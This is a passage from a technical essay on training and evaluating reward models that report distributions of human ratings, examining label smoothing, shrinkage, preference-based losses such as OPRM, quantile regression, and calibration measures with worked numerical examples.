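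An adjustment of 0.001 makes little difference and is far too small to account for the uncertainty in a real panel. If 80% of people would give a response the top rating, three raters will all give it that rating 51% of the time. Li and colleagues say that their smoothing reflects the natural variability of human preferences, but they chose the amount without estimating that variability.

### Shrinking a small histogram

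Moving a small panel's histogram toward the dataset's overall rating frequencies can bring it closer to p. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. It uses the same arithmetic as label smoothing, but the data determine the direction and the amount.

Suppose raters across the dataset give the ratings 1 to 5 with frequencies b = (0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30). In the running example, three people rate the response 5, 5 and 1. Averaging their histogram with b gives the estimate (0.22, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.48).

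| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Histogram of three ratings | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Halfway to the overall frequencies | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The squared error, summed over the ratings, falls from 0.107 to 0.019. Other panels would give other results, so the average over all possible panels matters more. If λ is the fraction of the way to b and n is the number of raters, the expected squared error is

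(1 − λ)²V/n + λ²D,

where V = 1 − Σpₖ² measures how much the raters disagree and D = Σ(pₖ − bₖ)² measures how unusual the response is. Here V is 0.715 and D is 0.095. With three raters, the expected error is 0.238 without shrinkage and 0.083 at the halfway point. With a hundred raters, going halfway would raise it from 0.007 to 0.026.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction, λ = c/(c + n), where c = V/D. In the example, c is about 7.5, so the best estimate treats the overall frequencies as 7.5 additional ratings. Their weight in the estimate is 72% with three raters and 7% with a hundred. Label smoothing with a fixed strength doesn't adjust to the number of raters.

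A developer cannot calculate c from this formula without knowing p, but can use held-out ratings in place of p. In Human-Residual Steering, Lyu and colleagues choose the strength by a leave-one-out test on validation data. In general, the developer hides one person's rating, shrinks the histogram of the others, scores the result against the hidden rating, repeats this for every rating, and picks the strength with the lowest average score. Lyu and colleagues use RPS for ordinal ratings and the Brier score for other labels. Because these scores are proper, the test favors the strength that brings the estimates closest to the true distributions on average.

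A single shrinkage strength for the whole dataset will still suit some responses better than others. The overall frequencies are usually less divided than the judgments of the most divisive responses, so shrinking toward them tends to understate the division on those responses.

Shrunk histograms are also a problem as training targets, because the report that minimizes expected cross-entropy is then the mixture (1 − λ)p + λb rather than p. With λ = 0.5, the best report in the example is (0.20, 0.10, 0.125, 0.225, 0.35). A well-chosen λ makes each histogram a better estimate by itself, but training on many responses already averages out much of the noise. Shrinkage is therefore best for estimating p for one response directly from its few ratings. For training, shrunk targets are worth using only if they improve a proper score on raw held-out ratings. Lyu and colleagues evaluate on the raw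 ratings whatever the training target.

### The claim that smoothing improves calibration

Li and colleagues justify smoothing partly by its effect on calibration. They cite *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019), which compared networks trained with and without uniform smoothing. The table gives each network's calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence in its top answer and how often that answer is correct. The last column uses temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's raw scores by a single number.

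| Task | No smoothing | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet (images) | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

In these tasks, each training example has one label that counts as correct. A large network can memorize nearly all of those labels and become almost certain of its answers. On new CIFAR-100 images, the network was right only about 72% of the time. Label smoothing lowered its confidence closer to that accuracy, which corrected an error caused by limited data.

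With human ratings, even a perfect model should be uncertain about the next rater's score. In the running example, smoothing would lower an honest 40% for rating 5 to 38%, which is slightly underconfident. A judge trained on too few ratings may be overconfident enough for smoothing to help, but the right amount of smoothing depends on how overconfident the judge is.

The same paper also found that smoothing in translation improved the calibration error but worsened the log score, which is strictly proper. Smoothing also removed information about the less likely labels. Müller and colleagues trained small networks to imitate larger ones on handwritten digits. A larger network trained with smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its imitator had a higher one (0.91% against 0.74%). The smoothed network gave all the wrong digits about the same probability,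 so the imitator could not learn which digits resemble each other. This loss matters for a distributional reward model because much of its purpose is to report the probabilities of the less common ratings.

*Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020) proposed training on smoothed labels first and then on the original labels. The aim was to speed up training, but the method also restores the right optimum because the final stage uses ordinary cross-entropy.

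More recent work on language models has mostly kept the older definition of calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), smoothing of 0.1 during fine-tuning consistently reduced calibration error on three multiple-choice tests without hurting accuracy. Each question on those tests has one correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about questions on which people's opinions differ.

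### Smoothing in preference training

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies label smoothing to a reward model that reads two responses, A and B, and gives the probability that each is better. If the label is A, the target gives A 90% and B 10%. The paper shows that this equals the standard loss for comparisons plus a penalty of 0.1 times A's raw score minus B's. Without the penalty, the loss on a single label would keep falling as this difference grows, but the penalty makes it lowest at a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model reports 90%.

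They call smoothing critical to training their reward model, but note that it has not helped language models much elsewhere and has sometimes made them worse. The complete system beat an ordinary generative reward model by 5.1 points on RewardBench, but it also had an extra stage of training on responses without preference labels, so that figure does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

If 70% of people prefer A and the smoothed targets are 0.9 and 0.1, the report that minimizes the loss is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. Careless raters would move it further toward 50%. If one label in ten were accidentally reversed, the best report under ordinary cross-entropy would already be 66%, and smoothing would lower it to about 63%. Smoothing may keep a model from memorizing reversed labels, but it does not correct their effect on the measured share of people who prefer A. A remains the more likely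 choice in all these cases, so a benchmark that counts only correct choices cannot detect the shift.

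## Reward models trained on comparisons, averages and quantiles

A person's preference for response A over response B does not show what rating they would give either one. Some reward models train only on such preferences but output a probability for every rating. Others train on ratings, but with a loss that depends only on the average or some quantiles of the distribution they output. In both cases, the loss determines only part of the distribution, and the rest depends on the model's starting point and architecture.

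### One comparison, many distributions

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces, reads a prompt and one response, and its report comes from its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9. Write aᵢ for the reported probability that A gets rating i, and bᵢ for the same probability for B. If we draw one rating from each report independently, the chance that A's is higher is

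P(A > B) = Σᵢ aᵢ(b₁ + … + bᵢ₋₁).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the chance that the chosen response gets the higher rating. If 70% of people prefer A, the expected loss is

−0.7 ln P(A > B) − 0.3 ln P(B > A).

This is the log score for a yes-or-no question, so it is lowest, at 0.611, when the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Many pairs of reports meet that condition, including these three.

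| Report for A | Report for B | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (certain) | 4 (70%) or 6 (30%) | 5 | 4.6 |
| 9 (70%) or 1 (30%) | 5 (certain) | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 (certain) | 4 (70%) or 9 (30%) | 5 | 5.5 |

In the first row, people agree about A but disagree about B, and in the second row the reverse is true. In the third row, B has the higher mean although most people prefer A. OPRM uses the mean as its reward, so one comparison doesn't even determine which response should get the higher reward. OPRM's distributions can have several peaks, which the paper argues lets it capture disagreement among annotators, but the loss doesn't determine which response's distribution should have them.

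### Why ties push the reports apart

OPRM's formula counts a tie as a failure. Write T for the chance that the two drawn ratings are equal, and w for the share of the untied draws that A wins. The expected loss then becomes

−0.7 ln w − 0.3 ln(1 − w) − ln(1 − T).

The last term penalizes overlap and is zero only if the two reports have no rating in common. The best reports therefore use separate ratings, even when people rate the two responses almost the same way. Suppose A and B both have the true distribution of the running example, (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40), and people who rate them equally choose at random, so half prefer A. The honest reports tie 28.5% of the time and have an expected loss of 1.029, compared with 0.693 for reports that never tie.

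A model that can't tell two responses apart has to report the same distribution for both. The overlap penalty is then lowest when the model gives each of the nine ratings a probability of 11%. The model could therefore report this distribution even if everyone would rate both responses a 5.

The paper proves that moving some of the chosen response's probability from rating k to k + 1 never lowers P(A > B), and concludes that training drives chosen responses toward 9 and rejected ones toward 1. But the gain from each move is proportional to bₖ, the probability that the rejected response gets rating k. Once all of the chosen response's probability is on higher ratings than any of the rejected response's, P(A > B) is already 1 and further moves don't raise it. Putting all the probability on 5 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one therefore does as well as putting it on 9 and 1.

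Independent draws cause another problem, because in a real comparison the same person judges both responses. Suppose strict raters give B a 1 and A a 2, while an equal number of lenient raters give B an 8 and A a 9. Everybody prefers A, but the honest reports imply that A wins only 75% of the time, since independent draws can pair a strict rating of A with a lenient rating of B. The honest reports have an expected loss of 0.288, while reporting 5 for A and 4 for B with certainty gives a loss of zero, so the honest reports are not even among those that minimize the expected loss.

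### Region flooding and the benchmark results

The OPRM researchers also wanted ratings to reflect absolute quality, so they labeled responses as bad, normal or good and assigned these tiers the ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. In the simpler version, region tuning, a pair of ratings counts as a success only if both ratings fall in the labeled tiers. For a good response chosen over a bad one, the loss is

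−ln(a₇ + a₈ + a₉) − ln(b₁ + b₂ + b₃).

For such pairs, this is a log score for each response's tier. It would reward honest tier shares if the labels came from many raters, but it does not determine how probability is divided within a tier. The researchers saw a weakness in that training no longer widened the gap between the responses. Region flooding enlarges the set of successful rating pairs from a square to a triangle, which restores the incentive to move the chosen response up and the rejected one down. It also pushes reports toward the ends of each range, whether or not people's ratings are there.

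They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 130,000 comparisons and tested them on four benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy. They also give averages without RewardBench because of its known contamination.

| Model | All four | Without RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the best earlier model | 71.3 | 66.2 |
| OPRM, 7B | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| OPRM, 14B | 72.6 | 67.0 |
| OPRM, 32B | 74.2 | 68.5 |
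| OPRM, 72B | 73.1 | 67.6 |
| OPRM, 32B, with region flooding | 73.9 | 68.9 |

A fairer test of the loss compares OPRM with Bradley–Terry, the standard single-score model. Bradley–Terry gives the probability that people prefer A over B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A 32B Bradley–Terry model scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower than OPRM on each benchmark and averaged about 72.7, so nearly half of OPRM's lead over GPT-4o came from something other than its loss.

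All these benchmarks count how often the best of two or more responses gets OPRM's highest mean rating, so they do not test the distributions. Region flooding reduced the 32B model's calibration error on the three tiers from 10.6% to 5.2%. But each response had a single correct tier, so this test could not show whether the model's distributions reflect divided opinion.

### How much more comparisons can settle

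With enough overlapping comparisons, far fewer distributions fit the data. Suppose we had five reference responses, and everyone would give the first a 1, the second a 2 and so on. If people break ties at random, the response in the running example would win 85%, 65%, 57.5%, 47.5% and 20% of its comparisons with them. The first figure is 100% minus half the share of people who would give the response a 1, so that share must be 30%. We can then work out the other shares in order from the remaining figures.

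But comparisons alone do not show which responses are suitable references. If a set of reports on the nine-point scale uses only ratings 1 to 5, changing every 5 to a 9 leaves every comparison result the same but can reverse which of two responses has the higher mean. More comparisons would also fail to distinguish strict raters from lenient ones if both groups rank all the responses in the same order. A developer needs at least some ratings to determine the scale.

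Most datasets also contain little direct overlap. UltraFeedback, one of OPRM's two training sources, has four responses per prompt, which allows only six different pairs. Any further overlap depends on the model generalizing across prompts.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the information in pairwise comparisons as the probability of preferring one response to another. Bradley–Terry training finds the single-score model closest to these probabilities in KL divergence. Better-connected comparisons make learning more efficient, but they still provide information about preferences, not ratings.

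Even a 50–50 split is ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall preference, but not whether disagreement is lasting or how many people had no preference to begin with. A group could choose A half the time because its members have a lasting disagreement, because their disagreement is temporary, or because they have no preference.

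| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | Would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice separates the second population from the others, and an option to abstain separates the third. Together, the two changes identify all three quantities that Saravanan and colleagues define. Their proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's stable views, so people who remember their first answer would make disagreement seem more lasting than it is. Repeated questions also show only that people divide over the pair, not whether A or B is the divisive response.

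### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) is an earlier method that tries to infer the distributions from comparisons anyway. It addresses "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. Its models output a distribution of utility (how good the response is to different people) in one of two forms.

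Like OPRM, the categorical form assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utilities, but it counts a tie as half a success, which removes the penalty for overlap. If the two ratings come from separate, randomly chosen people who break ties at random, honest reports achieve the lowest expected loss, but so do many other reports.

The other form gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer A is

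Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Only the sum of the variances matters, so exchanging them doesn't change the loss, and one comparison again cannot show which response divides people. With more responses, the assumed shape helps. Four responses have eight means and standard deviations, two of which merely set the zero and unit of the scale, and their six pairs supply six probabilities. Counting unknowns is not a proof, though. If all the means are equal, every probability is 50% whatever the variances are.

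In a simulation, the method found the divisive options. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued it at a; from 0.8 upward, half of people valued it at 2a and the rest at zero. An option at 0.9 therefore beats both 0.1 and 0.7 exactly half the time. An option that everyone considers mediocre would not do this. Both forms of the model correctly reported a high variance from 0.8 upward.

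This success does not hold in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method will, for some populations, rank options wrongly by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons between all pairs. In one of their examples, the users of a college admissions assistant mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need the information benefit greatly. Comparisons record what the majority prefers, but not how strongly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise finds that anonymous preferences are not enough to determine the expected reward when people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method recovers the full distribution accurately.

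### Grading the preference

Some datasets ask how much better one response is, and two recent frameworks use these grades differently. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert each grade into a number Z from 0 to 1 and use it as a soft label:

−Z ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − Z) ln σ(r_B − r_A).

Liu and colleagues prove that only the average grade matters, because the loss is linear in the grade Z. The average is 0.5 both when all raters call two responses equal and when half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

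The paper assumes that the average grade equals the share of people who prefer A. To make this more plausible, it suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. The assumption can fail if annotators instead report their own feelings. For example, if 70% find A slightly better (a grade of 0.75) and 30% find B clearly better (a grade of 0), the average grade is 0.525, so the model predicts that 52.5% prefer A when 70% actually do.

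In their experiment, they used a strong reward model's preference probabilities as the true ones and generated labels from them that satisfied the assumption. For a small Llama model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two grades to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. For a small Gemma model, it rose from 82.4% with two grades to 85.8% with either three or five. Finer grades helped, but the experiment could not test whether human grades meet the assumption.

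Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, predict the grade itself. Their model subtracts B's score from A's and learns thresholds that divide the possible differences into seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". If s is the difference in scores and ζ_k is the threshold above grade k, then

P(grade ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − s).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed grade. This is cross-entropy, so it is strictly proper for the graded comparison. An older method, which multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, is not strictly proper. If 70% of people slightly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, the model minimizes that loss by predicting that only 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%, prefer A.

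Afsharrad and colleagues' model still cannot report some distributions honestly, because it has only one adjustable number, s, for each pair of responses. With symmetric thresholds, which usually worked best, s = 0 is the best value both when everyone judges the two responses equal and when half judge the first significantly better and half judge it significantly worse, so the model gives the same report in both cases. Even an honest distribution of grades would not reveal the ratings themselves.

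On 448 test pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Ordinary reward models with thresholds added after training reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The symmetric model also had the highest average accuracy in seven of twelve comparisons, which covered two accuracy benchmarks, three language models and two training sets. But accuracy is a weak check on the grades, because shifting labels by one grade left average accuracy on RewardBench between 81% and 85%, even when every label was shifted.

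### Squared error fixes only the mean

A judge can also train on ratings by comparing its expected rating with the observed one. If m is the mean of the report, the expected squared error in the running example is

(m − 3.25)² + 2.99.

The last term is the variance of people's ratings. Every report with a mean of 3.25 minimizes the loss, including (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0), which shows none of the division among people, and (0.4375, 0, 0, 0, 0.5625), which puts every rating at 1 or 5. The loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

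*REAL* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method for judges that adds a cross-entropy term for the text the judge should write, including its rating. If the training labels are individual ratings, the added term removes the ambiguity, because the honest report minimizes both terms and no other report minimizes the cross-entropy. The combined loss is therefore strictly proper for the rating at any positive weight on the cross-entropy term. But if the dataset keeps only the average, rounded to 3, both terms are lowest when the judge is certain that the rating is 3.

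### Quantiles and the steps of a rating scale

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains a model to output quantiles instead. A quantile at level τ is a value with a share τ of the ratings at or below it, so the median is the quantile at 0.5. The *pinball loss* for a reported value v and an observed rating y is

τ(y − v) if y ≥ v, and (1 − τ)(v − y) otherwise.

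The argument for the median and absolute error also applies here. The expected loss has a slope of F(v) − τ, where F(v) is the share of people at or below v, so the loss falls as v increases until F(v) reaches τ.

Because ratings are discrete, their quantiles are too. In the running example, the best values at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 1, 4 and 5. At level 0.3, every value from 1 to 2 gives the same minimum expected loss, 0.675, because exactly 30% of people give a 1. The quantiles at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 can't distinguish the example from many other distributions, such as (0.20, 0.20, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40).

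Dorka uses 19 quantile levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, which determine the cumulative probabilities to within about five percentage points. In the example, rating 3 has a 5% share, between cumulative probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45. Rating 2 is among the best values at the 0.40 level, and rating 4 is among the best at the 0.45 level, so an optimal set of quantiles can leave out rating 3.

Dorka fits these quantiles separately for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, then adds up the attributes' quantiles at each level using weights chosen by a second network. This gives the right distribution only if the people who rate one attribute highly also rate the others highly. Suppose a response's helpfulness and safety each get a 0 from half of people and a 1 from the other half, and the two attributes have equal weights. If the people who find the response helpful are exactly those who find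 it unsafe, everyone's combined score is 0.5. Adding the quantiles instead gives half of people a 0 and half a 1.

The second network learns only from comparisons of the combined distribution's mean, so training never corrects the distribution's spread. Dorka also does not train on conflicting ratings of the same response, leaving that to future work. Without such ratings, the spread may mostly reflect what the model cannot predict about a response rather than how much people disagree about it.

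The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a model of the same size that predicts one value per attribute. Dorka suspects that the new model handles conflicting annotations better, but points out that a benchmark based on single scores doesn't test the main advantage of predicting a distribution.

### When the policy needs more than a mean

If reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward, as in DPRM, it uses only the mean of each report. Squared error on individual ratings is then enough to elicit that mean, provided the developer accepts the numerical distances between ratings. Comparisons give a weaker guarantee because they don't determine the mean.

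The spread matters when the developer wants to avoid responses that some people would find very bad. Dorka does this by replacing each possible reward r with −e^(−λr), where a larger λ gives more weight to low rewards. With λ = 1, the honest report in the running example is worth as much as a guaranteed rating of 2.03, while the report (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0) is worth as much as a guaranteed 3.17. Squared error scores the two reports equally, so it leaves the risk-averse reward largely undetermined.

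Dorka trained one language model with this reward and another with the mean. The first model's responses got higher estimates for the lowest reward quantiles and about the same expected reward. But these estimates came from the reward model used in training, so they don't show that people would find fewer of the responses terrible.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide better evidence that the spread a reward model learns from comparisons can be useful. They combined comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness, without labeling which was which. They measured how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm.

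| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging responses by their 1% quantile more than halved the categorical model's error rate without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. The spread evidently contained information about the conflict between the two goals. This result does not show that the 1% quantile estimates what the least satisfied 1% of people think.

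Flagging divided opinion requires more, because the developer has to know which response divides people and how they divide. Comparisons can supplement individual ratings for this purpose, but adding OPRM's loss to cross-entropy on ratings would penalize honest reports that overlap. Counting each tie as half a win removes that penalty, but the combined loss is strictly proper only if the comparisons behave like independent ratings from separate people. When one person judges both responses, the comparison term can still bias the reports.

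## Checking whether reported distributions match people

After training on a strictly proper loss, a developer still has to check how closely the model's reports match people's ratings. If hundreds of people have rated a response, comparing the report with a histogram of their ratings is enough. With only three or four ratings per response, the developer has to pool many responses and test calibration, which means comparing the reported probabilities with how often people gave each rating.

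*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) ranks definitions of calibration by strength. The strongest, auto-calibration, requires that among all responses given the same report, people's ratings match the reported proportions exactly. Honest reports always meet this condition. But a judge rarely gives the same five probabilities twice, so there are seldom enough responses to group this way, and researchers test a weaker condition instead. The most popular weaker test in machine learning can pass a badly wrong report and fail an honest one.

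### Why confidence in the top rating is not enough

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence in its most probable label and how often that label is correct. Researchers group predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

Suppose a model reports (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40) for the running example, where p = (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40). If a prediction counts as correct when a randomly chosen rater gives a 5, the model's 40% confidence is right and its calibration error is zero. But the model reports half the true share of people who would give a 1 and three times the true share who would give a 3. Resin and colleagues give an example where the model also gets the most common label wrong. It reports 40%, 30% and 30% for three labels whose true shares are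 40%, 50% and 10%. Its confidence in the first label is correct, although the second is more common.

The test gets worse when researchers count a prediction as correct only if it matches the most common label. If 5 is the most common rating and 40% of people give it, a model that honestly reports 40% looks badly underconfident. It could remove this error only by reporting that everyone gives a 5.

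*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labeled each pair of sentences. It compares RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI, with a perfect predictor that reports the share of people who chose each label. Average distance in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between reported and human shares, which is the fraction of probability on the wrong labels.

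| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from human shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The perfect predictor has the worst calibration error because the most common label received only about 75% of the votes on average. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, removed most of RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its reports only a little closer to people's opinions. It also produced fewer nearly perfect reports as well as fewer very bad ones.

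Baan and colleagues call their distance a proper scoring rule, but with one rating it equals one minus the probability of the observed label, which is the improper linear penalty. This matters little with 100 votes but a great deal with three. The title of their paper is also stronger than their argument, which shows only that the majority label is the wrong outcome to test against. If each person's rating counts as a separate outcome, the honest report's 40% is perfectly calibrated.

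### Temperature scaling with majority labels and with full distributions

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, so each reported probability qₖ becomes proportional to qₖ^(1/T). A temperature above 1 flattens the reported distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. At T = 3.48, for example, (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) becomes about (0.55, 0.27, 0.18).

Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labels, so the result depends on what those labels represent. Suppose 70% of people would answer yes to every question in a test set, and a judge reports 70% each time. If the held-out labels are individual answers, the best temperature is 1, which leaves the honest reports unchanged. If the labels are majority answers, every label is yes, and cross-entropy keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero and the reports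 approach 100%.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and on the parts of ChaosNLI taken from SNLI and MNLI. Dogah tested three image networks on the photographs and three language models on each part of ChaosNLI, and ran each of these nine configurations with three random seeds.

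For each configuration, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels in a validation set, using cross-entropy. Dogah fitted a second to the full human distributions in half of the test data, using the Brier score, and compared the two temperatures on the other half. The table omits two of the image networks, whose gaps were 0.002 and 0.003. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the single-label temperature and the second is for the human-distribution temperature.

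| Model and data | Accuracy | Calibration error against single labels | Brier score against human shares | Brier gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 88.6% | 0.020 / 0.022 | 0.139 / 0.136 | 0.003 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 74.8% | 0.091 / 0.130 | 0.184 / 0.140 | 0.045 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 71.2% | 0.108 / 0.099 | 0.206 / 0.156 | 0.050 |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 53.4% | 0.155 / 0.060 | 0.318 / 0.265 | 0.053 |
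| DistilBERT, MNLI | 50.1% | 0.241 / 0.041 | 0.302 / 0.169 | 0.134 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 53.1% | 0.204 / 0.054 | 0.284 / 0.165 | 0.119 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 52.3% | 0.149 / 0.054 | 0.232 / 0.158 | 0.074 |

The second temperature scored better in all nine configurations, by 0.002 to 0.134. Dogah had chosen it to minimize the same score on the same kind of data, so this result was almost guaranteed, and the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. The average gap was 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for language. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, left gaps of similar size.

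Majority labels may not explain the whole gap. In five of the six language configurations, the temperature fitted to human distributions had a lower calibration error than the one fitted to single labels (in one case 0.041 compared with 0.241), even when tested against single labels, where the latter should do well. The choice of examples may also contribute, since the validation examples were probably easier than those in ChaosNLI, which were chosen because the original annotators had disagreed. Fitting both temperatures to the same half of ChaosNLI, one to majority labels and one to full distributions, would isolate the effect of the labels.

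The evidence that larger models have larger gaps is also weak. On MNLI the order is reversed. Dogah considers that result inconclusive because it judges the models' accuracy to be near chance, but their accuracy was 50% to 53%, while guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%. BERT-large was also no more accurate on SNLI than on MNLI, yet Dogah counts its larger gap on SNLI as support.

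Even at the better temperature, language models had Brier scores of 0.14 to 0.27. With 100 raters and three labels, honest reports would average less than 0.01. Adjusting the temperature can't close this gap because it never changes the order of the probabilities. At any temperature, the report (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40) gives ratings 1 to 4 equal probabilities.

### Reliability at each cut point

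For ordered outcomes, a developer can instead test the cumulative probabilities by comparing them with the observed frequencies at each cut point. Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) describe this approach in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* for medical predictions such as five degrees of heart disease. They suggest it may be more sensible than testing each category separately, depending on the decision that the prediction supports.

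In a hypothetical test set, half of the responses divide people as in the running example, and the other half are mediocre, with the true distribution (0.10, 0.10, 0.35, 0.35, 0.10). Both kinds have a mean rating of 3.25. The table shows cumulative probabilities.

| | 1 | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive responses | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Mediocre responses | 10% | 20% | 55% | 90% |
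| All responses | 20% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Judge certain of a 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A judge that always puts all its probability on 4 is wrong by 20, 30, 50 and 25 percentage points at the four cuts. A judge that always reports the overall frequencies, (0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25), is exactly right at all four. It is also auto-calibrated, although its reports don't distinguish one response from another.

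A third judge swaps the two true distributions, so it reports divisive responses as mediocre and mediocre ones as divisive. Its average report equals the overall frequencies, so it passes a test of averages, which Resin and colleagues call marginal calibration. It fails at the cut points, because 30% of people give a 1 when it reports 10%, and 10% do when it reports 30%.

With real data, Edlinger and colleagues summarize calibration at each cut point by fitting a line that predicts the log-odds of the outcome from the reported log-odds. A calibrated model has a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means its probabilities are too extreme. In their simulations, models that assumed each predictor had the same effect at every cut point often had slopes far from 1 when that assumption was false, even with large datasets. A judge that gives each rating its own raw score does not make this assumption.

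### Splitting a score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Calibration can't distinguish the honest judge from the one that always reports the overall frequencies, but a proper score can. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that explain the difference. At one cut point, suppose nⱼ of the n ratings belong to responses with a reported probability of zⱼ. Write oⱼ for the observed frequency in that group and ō for the overall frequency. The average Brier score is then

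(1/n) Σ nⱼ(zⱼ − oⱼ)² − (1/n) Σ nⱼ(oⱼ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term, *reliability*, measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. The second, *resolution*, measures how well the reports separate responses that people rate differently. The third, *uncertainty*, is the score of a judge that always reports the overall frequency. Adding each term across the four cut points gives the same three terms for the ranked probability score (RPS). In the imaginary test set, uncertainty is 0.8075 for every judge.

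| Judge | Expected RPS | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7625 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Overall frequencies | 0.8075 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped reports | 0.9425 | 0.180 | 0.045 |
| Certain of a 4 | 1.25 | 0.4425 | 0 |

The honest judge scores only 6% better than the judge that reports overall frequencies, so even a small difference in RPS can matter. The swapped reports get full credit for resolution because they still separate the two kinds of responses, and a user who knew about the swap could reverse it.

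### Histograms that show reports that are too narrow or too wide

Forecasters also use the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which shows where each outcome falls within the reported distribution. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the PIT is the reported cumulative probability of the observed value. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Each rating corresponds to an interval instead of a single value. In the running example, a rating of 4 covers the interval from 0.45 to 0.60 under the honest report. One method picks a random point in the interval. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a nonrandom version that spreads each rating's weight evenly over its interval. The developer then adds up the weights for all the ratings and draws a histogram.

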